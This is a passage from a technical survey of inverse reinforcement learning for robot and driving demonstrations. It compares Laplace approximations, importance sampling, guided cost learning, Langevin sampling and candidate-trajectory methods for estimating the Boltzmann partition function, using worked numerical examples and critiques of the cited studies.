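| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The driving styles are easy to recognize, although the learned tailgater drove 15% slower than the human one. This was an impressive result in 2012 for a system that grids could not handle. But nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, and similar average behavior does not show that the approximate Z was close to the exact one. The simulated experiments have known rewards, but their demonstrations came from optimizers rather than the Boltzmann model, so they don't test the likelihood's accuracy either.

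### A better route on the other side

Suppose two routes pass an obstacle, one on each side. The person takes the left route, but the right route earns 3 more units of reward. If the reward peaks at each route with the same curvature, the right route contributes e³ (about 20) times as much to Z. The exact Boltzmann model gives the left route a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. The approximation fits a Gaussian to the left peak and gives it all the probability, so it makes the demonstration about 21 times too likely.

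The error matters because it differs between candidate rewards. Suppose one reward makes the right route 3 units better than the left, another makes it 3 units worse, and both give the left peak the same shape. Under the exact model, a single demonstration on the left favors the second reward by a factor of 20, and five favor it by a factor of about 3 million. The approximation gives both rewards the same likelihood, however many of these demonstrations we collect.

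Levine and Koltun reply that people often optimize only locally. Their example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. If this driver never considered the better route, an observer using the exact integral would wrongly infer that the driver dislikes it. Expanding around the demonstration is therefore both a shortcut and a psychological assumption that the person considered only small variations on what they did.

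I think the reply is convincing for a driver in an unfamiliar city, but less so for someone guiding a cup past a laptop in plain view. The planar experiment can't show which kind of person is more common, because its locally optimal demonstrator was an optimizer that Levine and Koltun set up to behave that way. They acknowledge that when demonstrations are globally optimal, their method doesn't use that fact, and methods that do can learn more from each demonstration.

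### Flat peaks, limits and jumps

The approximation can fail even with a single route. Take a one-dimensional reward of −u⁴, whose peak is much flatter than a quadratic one.

| Demonstrated u | Exact density | Approximate density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

At the best action, the reward's curvature is zero, so the approximate likelihood is zero too. A worse action gets a higher approximate likelihood because the reward curves more sharply there. The approximate densities integrate to 1.5 over all actions instead of 1, because a separate quadratic is fitted at each demonstration.

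Limits on actions cause a different error. Suppose a driver's ideal acceleration is 3, the reward is −(u − 3)²/2, and the car can only reach 1. The driver's best available action is to accelerate at 1, and its exact density is 2.4. But the reward still slopes upward at the limit, and the approximation lowers the density for that slope as if the driver had made a mistake. It also includes impossible accelerations in Z. The resulting density is 0.054, about 44 times too low. An observer using the approximation to estimate the ideal acceleration from this demonstration would get 1, the car's limit.

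Levine and Koltun require features to have derivatives, though these can be estimated numerically, and they warn that discontinuous features are poorly suited to their method. A fixed penalty for touching an obstacle has no slope or curvature except at the moment of contact, so it does not affect the likelihood of a path that never touches the obstacle.

The laptop penalty from the household example causes a similar problem because it is zero outside a set radius. If a person carries the cup well outside this radius, the penalty has no slope or curvature along their path, so the approximation gives no information about the laptop weight. The local method ignores the evidence from the routes the person didn't take and models the detour as a careless attempt at an efficient path. Features that change gradually everywhere, like the bumps in the planar experiment, reduce this problem.

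### Expanding around the optimum

Some robotics researchers expand around the best trajectory instead. The slope is zero there, and if C* is the lowest cost and H now holds the curvatures of the cost,

Z ≈ exp(−C*) × (2π)^(d/2) × |H|^(−1/2).

When the approximation is expanded around the best route, the likelihood depends on how far the demonstration's cost exceeds that route's cost. In the two-route example, the left route gets a probability of about 5.0%, close to the exact 4.7%. If the routes were equally good, the approximation would count only one and make Z half its true size. With n equally curved routes, the error in log Z is at most log n, whereas the error from expanding around a bad demonstration has no such bound. However, a planner has to find the best route for every candidate cost function, and it may fail to do so.

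Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, use this expansion to predict which object a person steering a robot arm wants to grasp. The person has moved from a start S to a current position U. For each goal, they compare the cost so far plus the lowest remaining cost with the lowest cost from S directly to the goal. If the cost is quadratic, the curvatures are the same for every goal and cancel, so

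P(goal) ∝ prior × exp(−(cost so far + lowest remaining cost − lowest cost from S)).

Suppose the cost is path length and we ignore curvature. The hand starts at (0, 0) and has moved straight to (3, 4), and the objects are at (6, 0) and (6, 8), both 5 units away. Reaching the first object through the current position takes 10 units instead of 6. The second is straight ahead, so reaching it requires no detour. With equal priors, the second object is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the first.

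Eight people used a body-tracking interface to steer a robot arm toward the farther of two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa applied this predictor to the recordings, with squared hand speed as the cost, and found that it identified the right object for more of each movement than a predictor that always picked the nearest one. The nearest-object predictor was at a disadvantage because the target was always the farther object, but they report that their predictor would still have done better after allowing for this. Their predictor made mistakes when two objects lay in line with the start, because a small sideways deviation made the farther one seem more likely. Some people also moved one joint at a time, which no cost based on path length would predict.

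These mistakes came from the cost function. The expansion is exact for a quadratic cost, so the study gives little evidence of how well the approximation would work around obstacles. Its accuracy would matter there, because a robot needs an estimate of its confidence as well as the most likely goal. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude from a user study that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

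Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, adapt the idea to people who correct a robot by pushing it. The robot converts a push into an intended trajectory ξ_H by bending its planned trajectory ξ_R, and it expands around ξ_R, its current best guess at the optimum. With θ as reward weights and α as a learning rate, the update is

θ_new = θ + α (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

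If the plan's total height above the table is 10, the push lowers it to 6, and α is 0.1, the reward weight on height falls by 0.4. Bajcsy and colleagues replace the model's expected features in the exact gradient with the features of the robot's single plan. Their approximation also has no curvature term.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a seven-joint arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. In all three, people spent less effort and time correcting the learning robot than a robot that yielded to pushes but then returned to its original plan. This is good evidence that the rule is useful, but weaker evidence for the approximation, because, as Bajcsy and colleagues point out, two methods with different justifications lead to similar updates.

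### Asking only whether the demonstration is optimal

Other methods don't use probabilities. If a movement is optimal and no limits are active, the gradient of the reward is zero, so these methods look for reward weights that make the gradient as small as possible. *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) takes this approach, and *Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) applies it to robot manipulation. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-gradient rule to problems with constraints. At an active limit, they allow the reward to keep increasing in the direction the limit blocks, so a driver who has floored the pedal can satisfy them exactly even if accelerating harder would increase the reward.

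For a weighted sum of features with gradients g_k, the simplest version minimizes

‖Σ_k θ_k g_k‖².

This is a quadratic function of the weights, so computers can minimize it quickly and reliably. But its minimum is at zero weights, where every movement is optimal. The Laplace likelihood rules out this solution because its ½ log|−H| term falls without limit as all the weights shrink toward zero. Methods that drop this term need a constraint instead, such as requiring the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one.

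The constraint doesn't do everything the curvature term did. Suppose the only features are efficiency and the laptop penalty, and the person takes the wide detour. The efficiency gradient is nonzero, while the laptop gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on the laptop penalty satisfies the constraint and makes the violation zero, so the method infers that the person cares only about the laptop. Replacing the laptop penalty with one for a vase in another room would give the same result. The Laplace likelihood rules out a reward made only of such a feature because that reward has no curvature at the demonstration.

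Minimizing the plain gradient also makes the result depend on the units. If one action is a joint angle and another is a force, measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians makes the slope along it 57 times smaller and almost removes it from the sum. The Laplace term gᵀH⁻¹g does not change, because the curvature changes with the units too.

### When other people react

*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extends Levine and Koltun's method to two people with different rewards. Each person treats the other as a random part of the environment, and a backward recursion computes Gaussian policies for both.

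They also tested applying the original method to each person separately, treating the other as a moving obstacle that never reacts. From 2,000 simulated interactions, this approach estimated one person's three reward weights at about 0.25, 1.03 and 1.95, when the true values were 0.40, 1.50 and 2.50. Rescaling cannot correct the estimates, because they are too low by different proportions. The errors came from ignoring the other person's reactions and not from the quadratic expansion, which was exact here because the rewards were quadratic and the dynamics linear.

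In a second simulation, a car approached a pedestrian at a crossing, and part of the car's reward was not quadratic. Muench and colleagues compared their local method with a much slower grid calculation. The two gave similar average movements, although the local method sometimes got stuck and slightly overshot or undershot, depending on its initial trajectory. Its predicted spread matched the grid's for the pedestrian, whose rewards were all quadratic, but was too small for the car.

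### Criticism from driving data and goal inference

In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue that the Laplace approximation is too inaccurate for complex cost functions. They learned cost functions for driving from two sets of highway recordings and measured the root-mean-square error of the predicted positions, in meters.

| Method | Massachusetts data, after 3 s | US-101 data, after 4 s |
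|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.023 | 4.919 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.987 | 4.530 |
| Comparison with one optimized trajectory | 0.786 | 1.874 |
| Sampling | 0.637 | 1.860 |

The Laplace method hardly improved on assuming that cars keep going as they are. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the method's poor approximation of the integral, but given the third row, I doubt that this is the whole explanation.

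That method also avoids estimating the integral, by comparing each demonstration with a single low-cost trajectory, and it did almost as well as sampling on the US-101 data. Looking beyond the demonstration may therefore have mattered more than averaging over many alternatives. The US-101 data also contained no steering or acceleration, so Xu and colleagues had to reconstruct both from recorded positions. The Laplace method uses slopes and curvatures at the demonstration, so it could be sensitive to errors in that reconstruction. Its one advantage was speed, as a pass through the Massachusetts data took about one minute, compared with three for sampling.

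More recently, in *Geometrically-Aware Goal Inference*, Pompetzki, Le and colleagues object that expanding around one optimal trajectory predicts only one way of reaching each goal, and that such methods often use straight-line costs that ignore obstacles. Their method starts a planner from many random trajectories so it can find several routes to each goal, then updates the goal probabilities using the length and smoothness of those routes. In a two-dimensional demonstration with three goals, obstacles misled a predictor based on Dragan and Srinivasa's, while the new method eventually identified the right goal. Pompetzki and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. It also changes both the number of routes considered and the treatment of obstacles, and a single expansion around a path that avoids the obstacles might have corrected much of the error.

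Other work from 2025 avoids the expansion. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* trains a model to estimate the goal directly from a trajectory. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates Z by importance sampling, and *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* builds a weighted set of comparison trajectories.

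### Tests for a particular problem

A researcher can check the quadratic approximation by evaluating the true reward around the peak of the fitted Gaussian. The reward should be 0.5 lower than at the peak one standard deviation away, and 2 lower two standard deviations away. For the reward −u⁴ and a demonstration at u = 0.5, the fitted peak is at 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.58. Moving one standard deviation to the right of the peak lowers the true reward by 0.68, but moving the same distance to the left raises it slightly. For a whole trajectory, the researcher would repeat this check along the directions in which the Gaussian is widest, because the quadratic has to hold over the longest distance there.

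To find routes that the local approximation misses, the researcher can run a planner from many starts after fitting the reward, then add up the contributions of the distinct peaks it finds. Each peak contributes exp(r)/√|−H|, up to a shared constant factor. If the demonstrated peak supplies 95% of the total, the other known routes hardly matter, but if it supplies 5%, the result depends on whether the person considered the other routes. The researcher has to repeat the check at other plausible weights, because an error in log Z affects the inferred reward only if it changes with the weights.

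On a problem small enough for a fine grid, a researcher can draw demonstrations from the exact Boltzmann model with known weights and check whether the approximation recovers those weights. The problem should include two routes and at least one action limit, because the approximation would automatically pass a purely quadratic test. Human data need a further check, because people may not follow the Boltzmann model over either set of options. An experimenter could let people practice both routes past an obstacle and then vary the length of one. If people who know both routes switch as the difference in length grows, an observer who looks only at the shape of their chosen path discards evidence about what they want.

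## Whether samples can estimate the integral

The quadratic approximation leaves out any route on the far side of an obstacle. Sampling can bring such routes back in, because a computer can draw trajectories from anywhere in the space and average over them. If it draws them from a density q, then

Z = ∫ exp(−βC(ξ)) dξ = the average of exp(−βC(ξ)) / q(ξ) over draws from q.

Importance sampling estimates this average from N draws:

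Ẑ = (w₁ + … + w_N) / N, where w_i = exp(−βC(ξ_i)) / q(ξ_i).

Dividing by q stops a region from counting more just because the sampler visits it often. For the three routes past the laptop at β = 1, Z is the sum of 0.135 for the wide route, 0.082 for the close one and 0.050 for the one over the laptop, which is 0.267. If a sampler picks the wide route 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the wide route's weight is 0.135/0.8, or 0.17, the close route's is 0.082/0.1, or 0.82, and the weight of the route over the laptop is 0.050/0.1, or 0.50. The average of these weights, with each counted in proportion to how often the sampler picks its route, is also 0.267.

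The same weights also estimate the expected features in the gradient, as Σ w_i Φ(ξ_i) / Σ w_i. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) writes out this gradient for cars that have to make room for one another. If one weight is much larger than the rest combined, the weighted average is close to the features of that one trajectory.

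### Why small samples overstate the likelihood

With only two draws, this sampler picks the wide route both times in 64% of cases. The estimate of Z is then 0.17 instead of 0.267, and the wide route appears to have a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.51. In the remaining cases the estimate is too high, so it equals Z on average.

The log-likelihood contains log Z, however, and the log of an estimate that is right on average is too low on average, because the logarithm flattens as its argument grows. Since Ẑ is never negative and averages Z, it exceeds kZ at most 1/k of the time, so log Ẑ is more than 3 too high in at most 5% of cases. No similar bound limits how often it is more than 3 too low. A typical small sample therefore makes the demonstrations look more probable than they are under the model.

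This error biases the fit because it varies across candidate costs and is larger for those that favor trajectories the sampler rarely draws. An optimizer that maximizes the estimated likelihood will therefore drift toward such costs. In a simple case, a person carries the cup at an average height of 0.8 and every sampled trajectory has a height of at least 1.0. Each unit added to the height weight lowers the demonstration's log-numerator by 0.8 and log Ẑ by at least 1.0, so the estimated likelihood grows without bound and has no maximum.

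Adding the demonstration to the set caps its probability at one, but the height weight still grows without limit. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* includes the demonstration in Z and also penalizes large weight changes in some of its tests. It acknowledges that trajectories outside the set may still be more probable than the demonstration under the learned cost.

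### How many samples a reach needs

The number of samples needed depends on how unequal the weights are. Let M be the mean squared weight after scaling the weights to average one. The standard error of Ẑ, as a fraction of Z, is √((M − 1)/N).

If exp(−βC) has the shape of a Gaussian with variance 1 and the sampler is a Gaussian with the same center but variance s², then M = s²/√(2s² − 1) in one dimension. When the dimensions are independent, the overall M is the product of the values for each dimension. A reach by a seven-joint arm over 20 time steps has 140 dimensions.

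| Sampler's variance | M in 1 dimension | M in 140 dimensions | Samples for a 10% standard error in 140 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | infinite | no number is enough |
| 0.9 | 1.006 | 2.4 | 140 |
| 1.1 | 1.004 | 1.8 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 1.061 | 3,800 | 380,000 |
| 2.0 | 1.155 | 560 million | 56 billion |

In one dimension, a sampler with twice the correct variance needs only 16 samples to estimate Z well. Over the whole reach, however, almost all of its draws land where exp(−βC) is tiny. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is typically between 1% and 2% of Z, so log Ẑ is more than 4 too low, and a single trajectory often contributes more than half of that estimate.

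M somewhat overstates the problem when only the order of magnitude is needed. In this example, trajectories drawn from the Boltzmann model have an average log weight of 13.5. The weights average one over the sampler's draws, so the sampler produces such trajectories roughly once in e^13.5, or 740,000, draws. Around a million samples would therefore give a rough value of Z. Real reaches are also smooth, and a sampler that produces equally smooth movements may be mismatched in far fewer than 140 directions. Each direction in which it matches exactly contributes a factor of one.

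A different bound holds in any number of dimensions. If no weight is more than R times another, M is at most (1 + R)²/(4R), which is about R/4 when R is large. When the sampler draws from the reference distribution, the weights are exp(−βC). If βC varies over a range of 10, R is about 22,000, M is at most 5,500, and 550,000 samples are enough for a 10% standard error. But a movement's cost adds up over its time steps, so longer movements usually have a wider range of costs. If βC varies over a range of 20, the bound on M rises to 120 million.

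Estimating one time step at a time makes the errors add instead of multiply. The causal-entropy recursion requires the log of an integral over a single action, which has seven dimensions for this arm. With a sampler of twice the right variance, M is 2.7, and 1,000 samples give an estimate of the log that is about 0.001 too low. If a controller's estimate of this log is within ε at every state, its estimate of the value of a 20-step movement is within 20ε. But each sampled action leads to a different next state, whose value is another integral. Drawing new samples at every such state would take 1,000^20 evaluations, so in practice the controller must use a fitted function for the later values, and ε then includes that function's error.

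### Staying close to the demonstration

Path-integral methods, such as that of Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2013), look for low-cost trajectories by starting from a demonstrated movement, which already has a low cost, and adding random variations to it. They then compare the demonstration with the variations. Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced in 2011, instead reweights trajectories drawn from a baseline policy. It can use recorded trajectories without a model of the dynamics, but it works well only if the baseline sometimes produces trajectories roughly like the demonstrator's.

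Variations around a demonstration give plenty of trajectories with moderate costs. But if they come from Gaussian noise with variance v and the estimator averages exp(−βC) without dividing by their density, it effectively adds a penalty of (distance from the demonstration)²/(2v) to βC. The estimate is then local in the same way as the Laplace likelihood. It can account for bumps and flat stretches in the cost that a quadratic would miss, but with small v it still leaves out the route on the other side of the obstacle. Dividing by the density removes the penalty in principle, but the weights have infinite variance if the noise has less than half the variance of the target, as in the first row of the table.

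*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* tests two path-integral methods on a simulated seven-joint arm that has to reach a target past four boxes. Both started from 20 noisy variations on the demonstration. One method kept this set throughout and learned a cost under which the arm stood nearly still. The other added trajectories from an optimal-control solver as it ran, ended with 55, and learned a cost under which the arm reached the target. This fits the argument against purely local samples, but a narrow sample may not have been the only cause of the first method's failure. The paper attributes that failure to two opposing features, one pulling the arm toward the goal and the other toward its resting posture.

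### Training the sampler along with the cost

The best sampler would draw trajectories in proportion to exp(−βC), because every weight would then equal Z and a single draw would be enough. That distribution is the Boltzmann model itself, which nobody can sample directly and which changes whenever the cost does. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) therefore alternates between two steps. It updates the cost using the current samples, then trains the sampler to match the new cost by minimizing

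average cost + average of log q, both over draws from q,

with β absorbed into the cost. The second term rewards variety. The sum equals KL(q‖p) − log Z, where p is the Boltzmann model, so it reaches its minimum when the sampler matches the model.

The paper reports tests on simulated tasks and on a real robot, which learned to place a dish in a rack and to pour from one cup to another. In these tests, the method handled harder tasks than earlier methods could, and it used fewer samples. The robot results are good evidence that the learned costs were useful for control, but a robot can pour well with a poor estimate of Z as long as the lowest-cost movement is a good one.

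A sampler trained this way can also miss regions that contribute much to Z, all of which importance sampling needs it to cover. If the model has two equally good low-cost regions and the sampler covers only one, KL(q‖p) is just log 2, or 0.69, above its minimum. Training therefore only weakly penalizes missing the other region, and small changes to the sampler won't reach it. Finn and colleagues point out that the estimate can have very high variance when the sampler misses low-cost trajectories.

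Their remedy is to mix in the demonstrations, which should have low costs under the fitted model. Half the trajectories come from the sampler and half from people, and each weight becomes

exp(−C) / (½ p̃ + ½ q),

where p̃ is a rough estimate of the demonstrations' density. If p̃ is the current model, exp(−C)/Z, no weight can exceed 2Z. This looks like an escape from the dimension problem, since weights with such a low ceiling have a small variance in any number of dimensions.

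But the formula now contains the Z that it is meant to estimate. If the demonstrations and the sampler's trajectories hardly overlap, each demonstration gets a weight of about 2Z, whatever value of Z went into the formula, and each sampled trajectory gets a weight near zero. The weights then average to about the same Z, so nearly any value satisfies the formula. The mixture helps when the sampler's trajectories are already close to the demonstrations. It also covers only the high-probability regions that people happened to use.

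### The adversarial version

Finn and colleagues prove that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data, while the generator learns to make this harder. Here the generator is the sampler, the real data are the demonstrations, and the discriminator gives the probability that a trajectory is a demonstration as

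D(ξ) = [exp(−C(ξ))/Z] / [exp(−C(ξ))/Z + q(ξ)].

Because the generator's density is known, this discriminator learns only the cost and Z, whereas an ordinary discriminator could be any neural network. Finn and colleagues show that the value of Z that minimizes the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate from the mixture. At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the cost equals that of the inverse-reinforcement-learning objective, and the generator's loss differs from the sampler's loss only by log Z, which is constant while the generator trains.

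The equivalence turns an integral into a classification problem, which people know how to solve with large neural networks, but it doesn't make the integral easier. In the 140-dimensional Gaussian example, with a sampler that has twice the right variance, a discriminator whose log Z was 5 too high or too low would still classify more than 97% of both demonstrations and samples correctly. Such high accuracy means that the two groups rarely overlap, which makes Z hard to estimate because only trajectories in the overlap help determine it.

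Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses an unrestricted discriminator and does not need the generator's density. Finn and colleagues note that the cost function then remains implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered. GAIL can therefore be used to copy a driver but not to find out what the driver wants.

Kurzer and colleagues apply guided cost learning with a tree search as the sampler. The search tries out sequences of driving actions and estimates the value of each action, and a softmax over these values selects one. Multiplying the selection probabilities along the trajectory gives its q. But steering and acceleration are continuous, and the softmax covers only the actions that the search explored. The resulting q leaves out how densely the search explored each region, so the estimate of Z still depends partly on where the search tends to explore.

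The paper reports that the learned rewards performed about as well as, or better than, rewards tuned by hand. In each scenario, the 50 expert trajectories came from the same planner that supplied the samples. The sampler could therefore produce trajectories much like the expert's, but it might not have been able to do so for human drivers.

### Running a Markov chain

A Markov chain produces samples by changing a trajectory a little at a time, with rules that make low-cost trajectories more common in the long run. Z cancels out of these rules, so they use only differences or slopes of the cost. The chain gives the average features, which are all the gradient requires, but not a value for Z.

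Xu and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which updates a sequence of driving commands u by

u_new = u − (δ²/2) × (slope of the cost at u) + δ × Gaussian noise.

The slope moves the commands toward lower cost, and the noise spreads them out. After enough small steps, the commands closely follow the Boltzmann distribution.

A chain may need many steps. Xu and colleagues chose 64 steps of size 0.1 to balance accuracy and computing time. In a direction where the cost has a curvature of 1, such a chain is still 73% of its initial distance from the optimum and has reached less than half the correct variance. It moves even less in flatter directions, where the Boltzmann model predicts the most variation. Their tests suggest that the chains had not settled. The table gives the average error, in meters, of predicted positions in the Massachusetts driving data, for chains that start from a fixed guess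 and for chains that start from the output of a neural network trained alongside the cost.

| Langevin steps | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start | 0.845 | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.672 | 0.636 |
| Start from a trained network | 0.804 | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.633 |

From 8 steps on, each doubling of the step count lowers the first row by almost the same amount, while the second row levels off. Eight steps from a good start do as well as 32 from a fixed one.

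Langevin sampling predicted drivers' positions much better than the Laplace likelihood did. Xu and colleagues also ran it without the noise, which reduces it to gradient descent toward one low-cost trajectory. Removing the noise raised the error only from 0.637 m to 0.660 m on the Massachusetts data, and from 1.860 m to 2.138 m on the US-101 data. Gradient descent alone therefore accounts for 93% of the improvement over Laplace on the first data set and 90% on the second.

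Sampling may matter more than this comparison suggests, because position error is a poor measure of how well a model samples. A model can predict the average path well and still be badly wrong about the spread of paths or the chance of a lane change. The driving results are therefore weak evidence about whether 64 noisy steps can estimate an average over all trajectories.

Chains also have trouble moving between valleys. A chain that moves in small steps must pass through high-cost trajectories to get from one side of an obstacle to the other, and the waiting time grows roughly exponentially with the height of the barrier. A barrier of 10 units multiplies it by about 22,000. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the trajectory a momentum, so it travels farther between random changes of direction and explores a single valley much faster, but it still rarely crosses a high barrier. Kretzschmar and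 colleagues, who used Hamiltonian sampling to learn how pedestrians walk around one another, treated the choice of side as a separate discrete decision, so the chain only has to sample the variation in paths that pass on a given side. This works well for a few people in a corridor, but the number of combinations of sides grows quickly with the number of people and obstacles.

### Lists of candidate trajectories

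Many driving models use a short list of candidate trajectories instead. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) assumes that a driver considers several trajectories, anticipates how other vehicles will respond to each, and picks one with Boltzmann probabilities. A generator produces smooth polynomial trajectories for options such as keeping or changing lanes at various speeds. The model replaces the integral Z with the sum of exp(reward) over these candidates.

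Restricting the family of trajectories reduces the dimension of the integral. If three numbers describe a candidate, such as its final lane position, final speed and duration, the integral has three dimensions. A sampler with twice the right variance in each dimension would have an M of 1.54 and need only 54 samples for a 10% standard error. But real drivers do not follow exact polynomials, so the model treats their smaller corrections as uninformative.

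A second price is easier to overlook. Huang and colleagues do not divide each term by the density of the generator. If g is that density, then as the number of candidates grows, the average over them approaches

∫ g(ξ) exp(−C(ξ)) dξ.

The generator's density has become the reference measure, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Suppose a generator produces ten speeds for each of three options: moving left, staying in lane and moving right. If all 30 candidates have the same cost, the model predicts a lane change two thirds of the time. If someone then raises the number of candidates for staying in lane to 40, to get finer speed control there, the predicted probability of a lane change falls to one third.

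The learned costs shift to compensate. For a driver who changes lanes in 10% of these situations, the inferred extra cost of changing lanes is 2.9 with the first generator and 1.5 with the second. Both models fit the same data and give the same probability of changing lanes. Testing each model on held-out driving with its own generator would not reveal the difference, but using the learned costs in another planner would.

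Huang and colleagues can reply that the driver considers only a limited set of candidates, and that a list matching this set would need no correction. Their finding that personalized rewards predict drivers better than a shared reward doesn't test whether drivers consider a limited set, since individual drivers can differ whichever candidates they consider. Without evidence about which candidates drivers consider, it is safer to divide by g where g is known and to state the intended reference measure separately.

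### Repeating the inference with different samples

In *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues used real demonstrations to measure how much the choice of samples matters. Twelve people practiced guiding a seven-joint arm by hand, then demonstrated how to carry a coffee mug in three tasks: close to the table, away from a laptop and away from their own body. For each task, the robot inferred the weights on three features, using a set of sampled trajectories in place of the full space. The researchers drew ten different sets at each of five sizes: 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories. For each demonstration, model and size, they added up the KL divergences between every pair of the ten resulting posterior distributions over the weights.

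With one demonstration of the laptop task, the Boltzmann posteriors varied significantly more from one trajectory set to another than those from LESS, the model that discounts trajectories with many similar alternatives, when the sets held 10, 30 or 100 trajectories (p < 0.001 for each). The difference was not significant at 300 or 1,000. Often the posteriors differed in confidence. In an example from the table task, two sets of 100 trajectories led to the same most probable weights under the Boltzmann model, but one posterior was much more spread out. The table task followed the same trend as the laptop task. In the task of avoiding the person's body, the difference was significant only at 1,000, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations for this task were more ambiguous.

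LESS probably gets some of its consistency from correcting for the sampler, because it measures crowding among the sampled trajectories. If a set happens to contain many trajectories near the laptop, LESS gives each of them less weight. This weight resembles an importance weight, but it is computed over the three features instead of the whole trajectory.

Pooling all 12 demonstrations of a task reversed the result. In the laptop task, the Boltzmann posteriors now agreed better than the LESS posteriors at the smallest set size, and disagreement shrank toward zero for both models as the sets grew. Bobu and colleagues explain that the Boltzmann model learns most from demonstrations in sparse regions. A single demonstration may fall in a sparse region of one set and a crowded region of another, but with 12, at least one is likely to be in a sparse region of every set, and it dominates the inference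 each time. Posteriors can agree without being accurate, and Bobu and colleagues say it remains unclear which model's pooled inferences were closer to what people wanted.

In the experiment, 300 trajectories could be enough, far fewer than the 56 billion in the Gaussian example, because the experiment estimated a different integral. The trajectories carried no importance weights, so the sums estimated an average under the sampling procedure's own density, and that average depends on only three features. All ten sets at a given size came from the same procedure. Their agreement therefore shows that adding more trajectories of the same kind would change little, but it doesn't show what a different procedure would have led to.

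### Comparing one trajectory at a time

Some recent methods use so few samples that they no longer estimate Z in any ordinary sense. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* solves for the best trajectory under the current cost, compares the demonstration with it, adjusts the weights and repeats. It accepts an adjustment only if the next solution comes closer to the demonstration in its features or cost. For the simulated arm, the method keeps only the latest solution, so the likelihood is

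1 / (1 + exp(−(C_solution − C_demonstration))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. It needs no reference measure, but it treats the person as if they had chosen between their own movement and one that a computer generated later.

The method used 14 trajectories, against 55 for the better of the two path-integral methods, and took less than half as long. Under the true cost, its movement came within 14% of the optimum, compared with 18% for that path-integral method. A solver also finds trajectories that noise around the demonstration would rarely produce. Early on, its trajectory went straight through the boxes, which led the method to raise the obstacle weights. These tests used a single optimal demonstration from a solver, so the method only had to find a cost that reproduced one trajectory. A person's repeated reaches would also vary, and comparing them with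 one optimized trajectory gives no direct way to fit that variation.

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* updates the cost as each piece of expert behavior arrives. The log of a sum prevents this, because every sample affects every other sample's share. The paper replaces log Ẑ with an upper bound that is a plain average over samples. Apart from terms that do not depend on the current cost parameters, the quantity to minimize becomes

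average cost of the demonstrations − average cost of the sampled trajectories,

with one sampled trajectory per demonstration. Each update lowers the cost of what the expert did and raises the cost of what the current controller did instead. Bajcsy and colleagues' rule for learning from a push has the same form, although the newer method also adapts the step size using the curvature of the cost.

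How far the bound can exceed log Ẑ depends on the spread of the weights. If the largest possible weight is R times the smallest, the gap can be as large as log((1 + R)²/(4R)), which is 8.6 for a cost range of 10 and a uniform sampler. The paper does not measure the gap and relies on its experimental results to show that the bound is good enough. A better argument for the update is that the difference between the demonstrated and sampled features is correct on average, even with one sample, if the sampler matches the Boltzmann model for the current cost. If the sampler doesn't match, the error remains because the update doesn't weight the samples.

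In simulated control tasks, the method earned a larger share of the expert's reward than guided cost learning did: 0.99 against 0.92 for balancing a pole, and 0.68 against 0.25 for driving a car up a hill. These figures average over all training episodes, so they favor methods that learn quickly, and the experts were trained controllers rather than people. The results show that the approach can learn a useful cost online, but that is not enough to establish how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

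Newer generative models could be better samplers, but q is easier to compute for some than for others. A normalizing flow turns Gaussian noise into a trajectory through a series of invertible steps, so the Jacobian determinants of the steps give the trajectory's exact density. Finn and colleagues suggested in 2016 that such models would suit their method. A diffusion model produces a trajectory by gradually removing noise. It can represent several separate routes well, but computing the density of a finished trajectory takes an additional calculation along the whole denoising path. Either kind could match the Boltzmann model much more closely than a single Gaussian does. With 140 dimensions the match would have to be very close, as the rows for variances of 1.1 and 1.5 show, and the sampler would have to maintain it as the cost changed.

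### Checks on an estimate of Z

The cheapest check is the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

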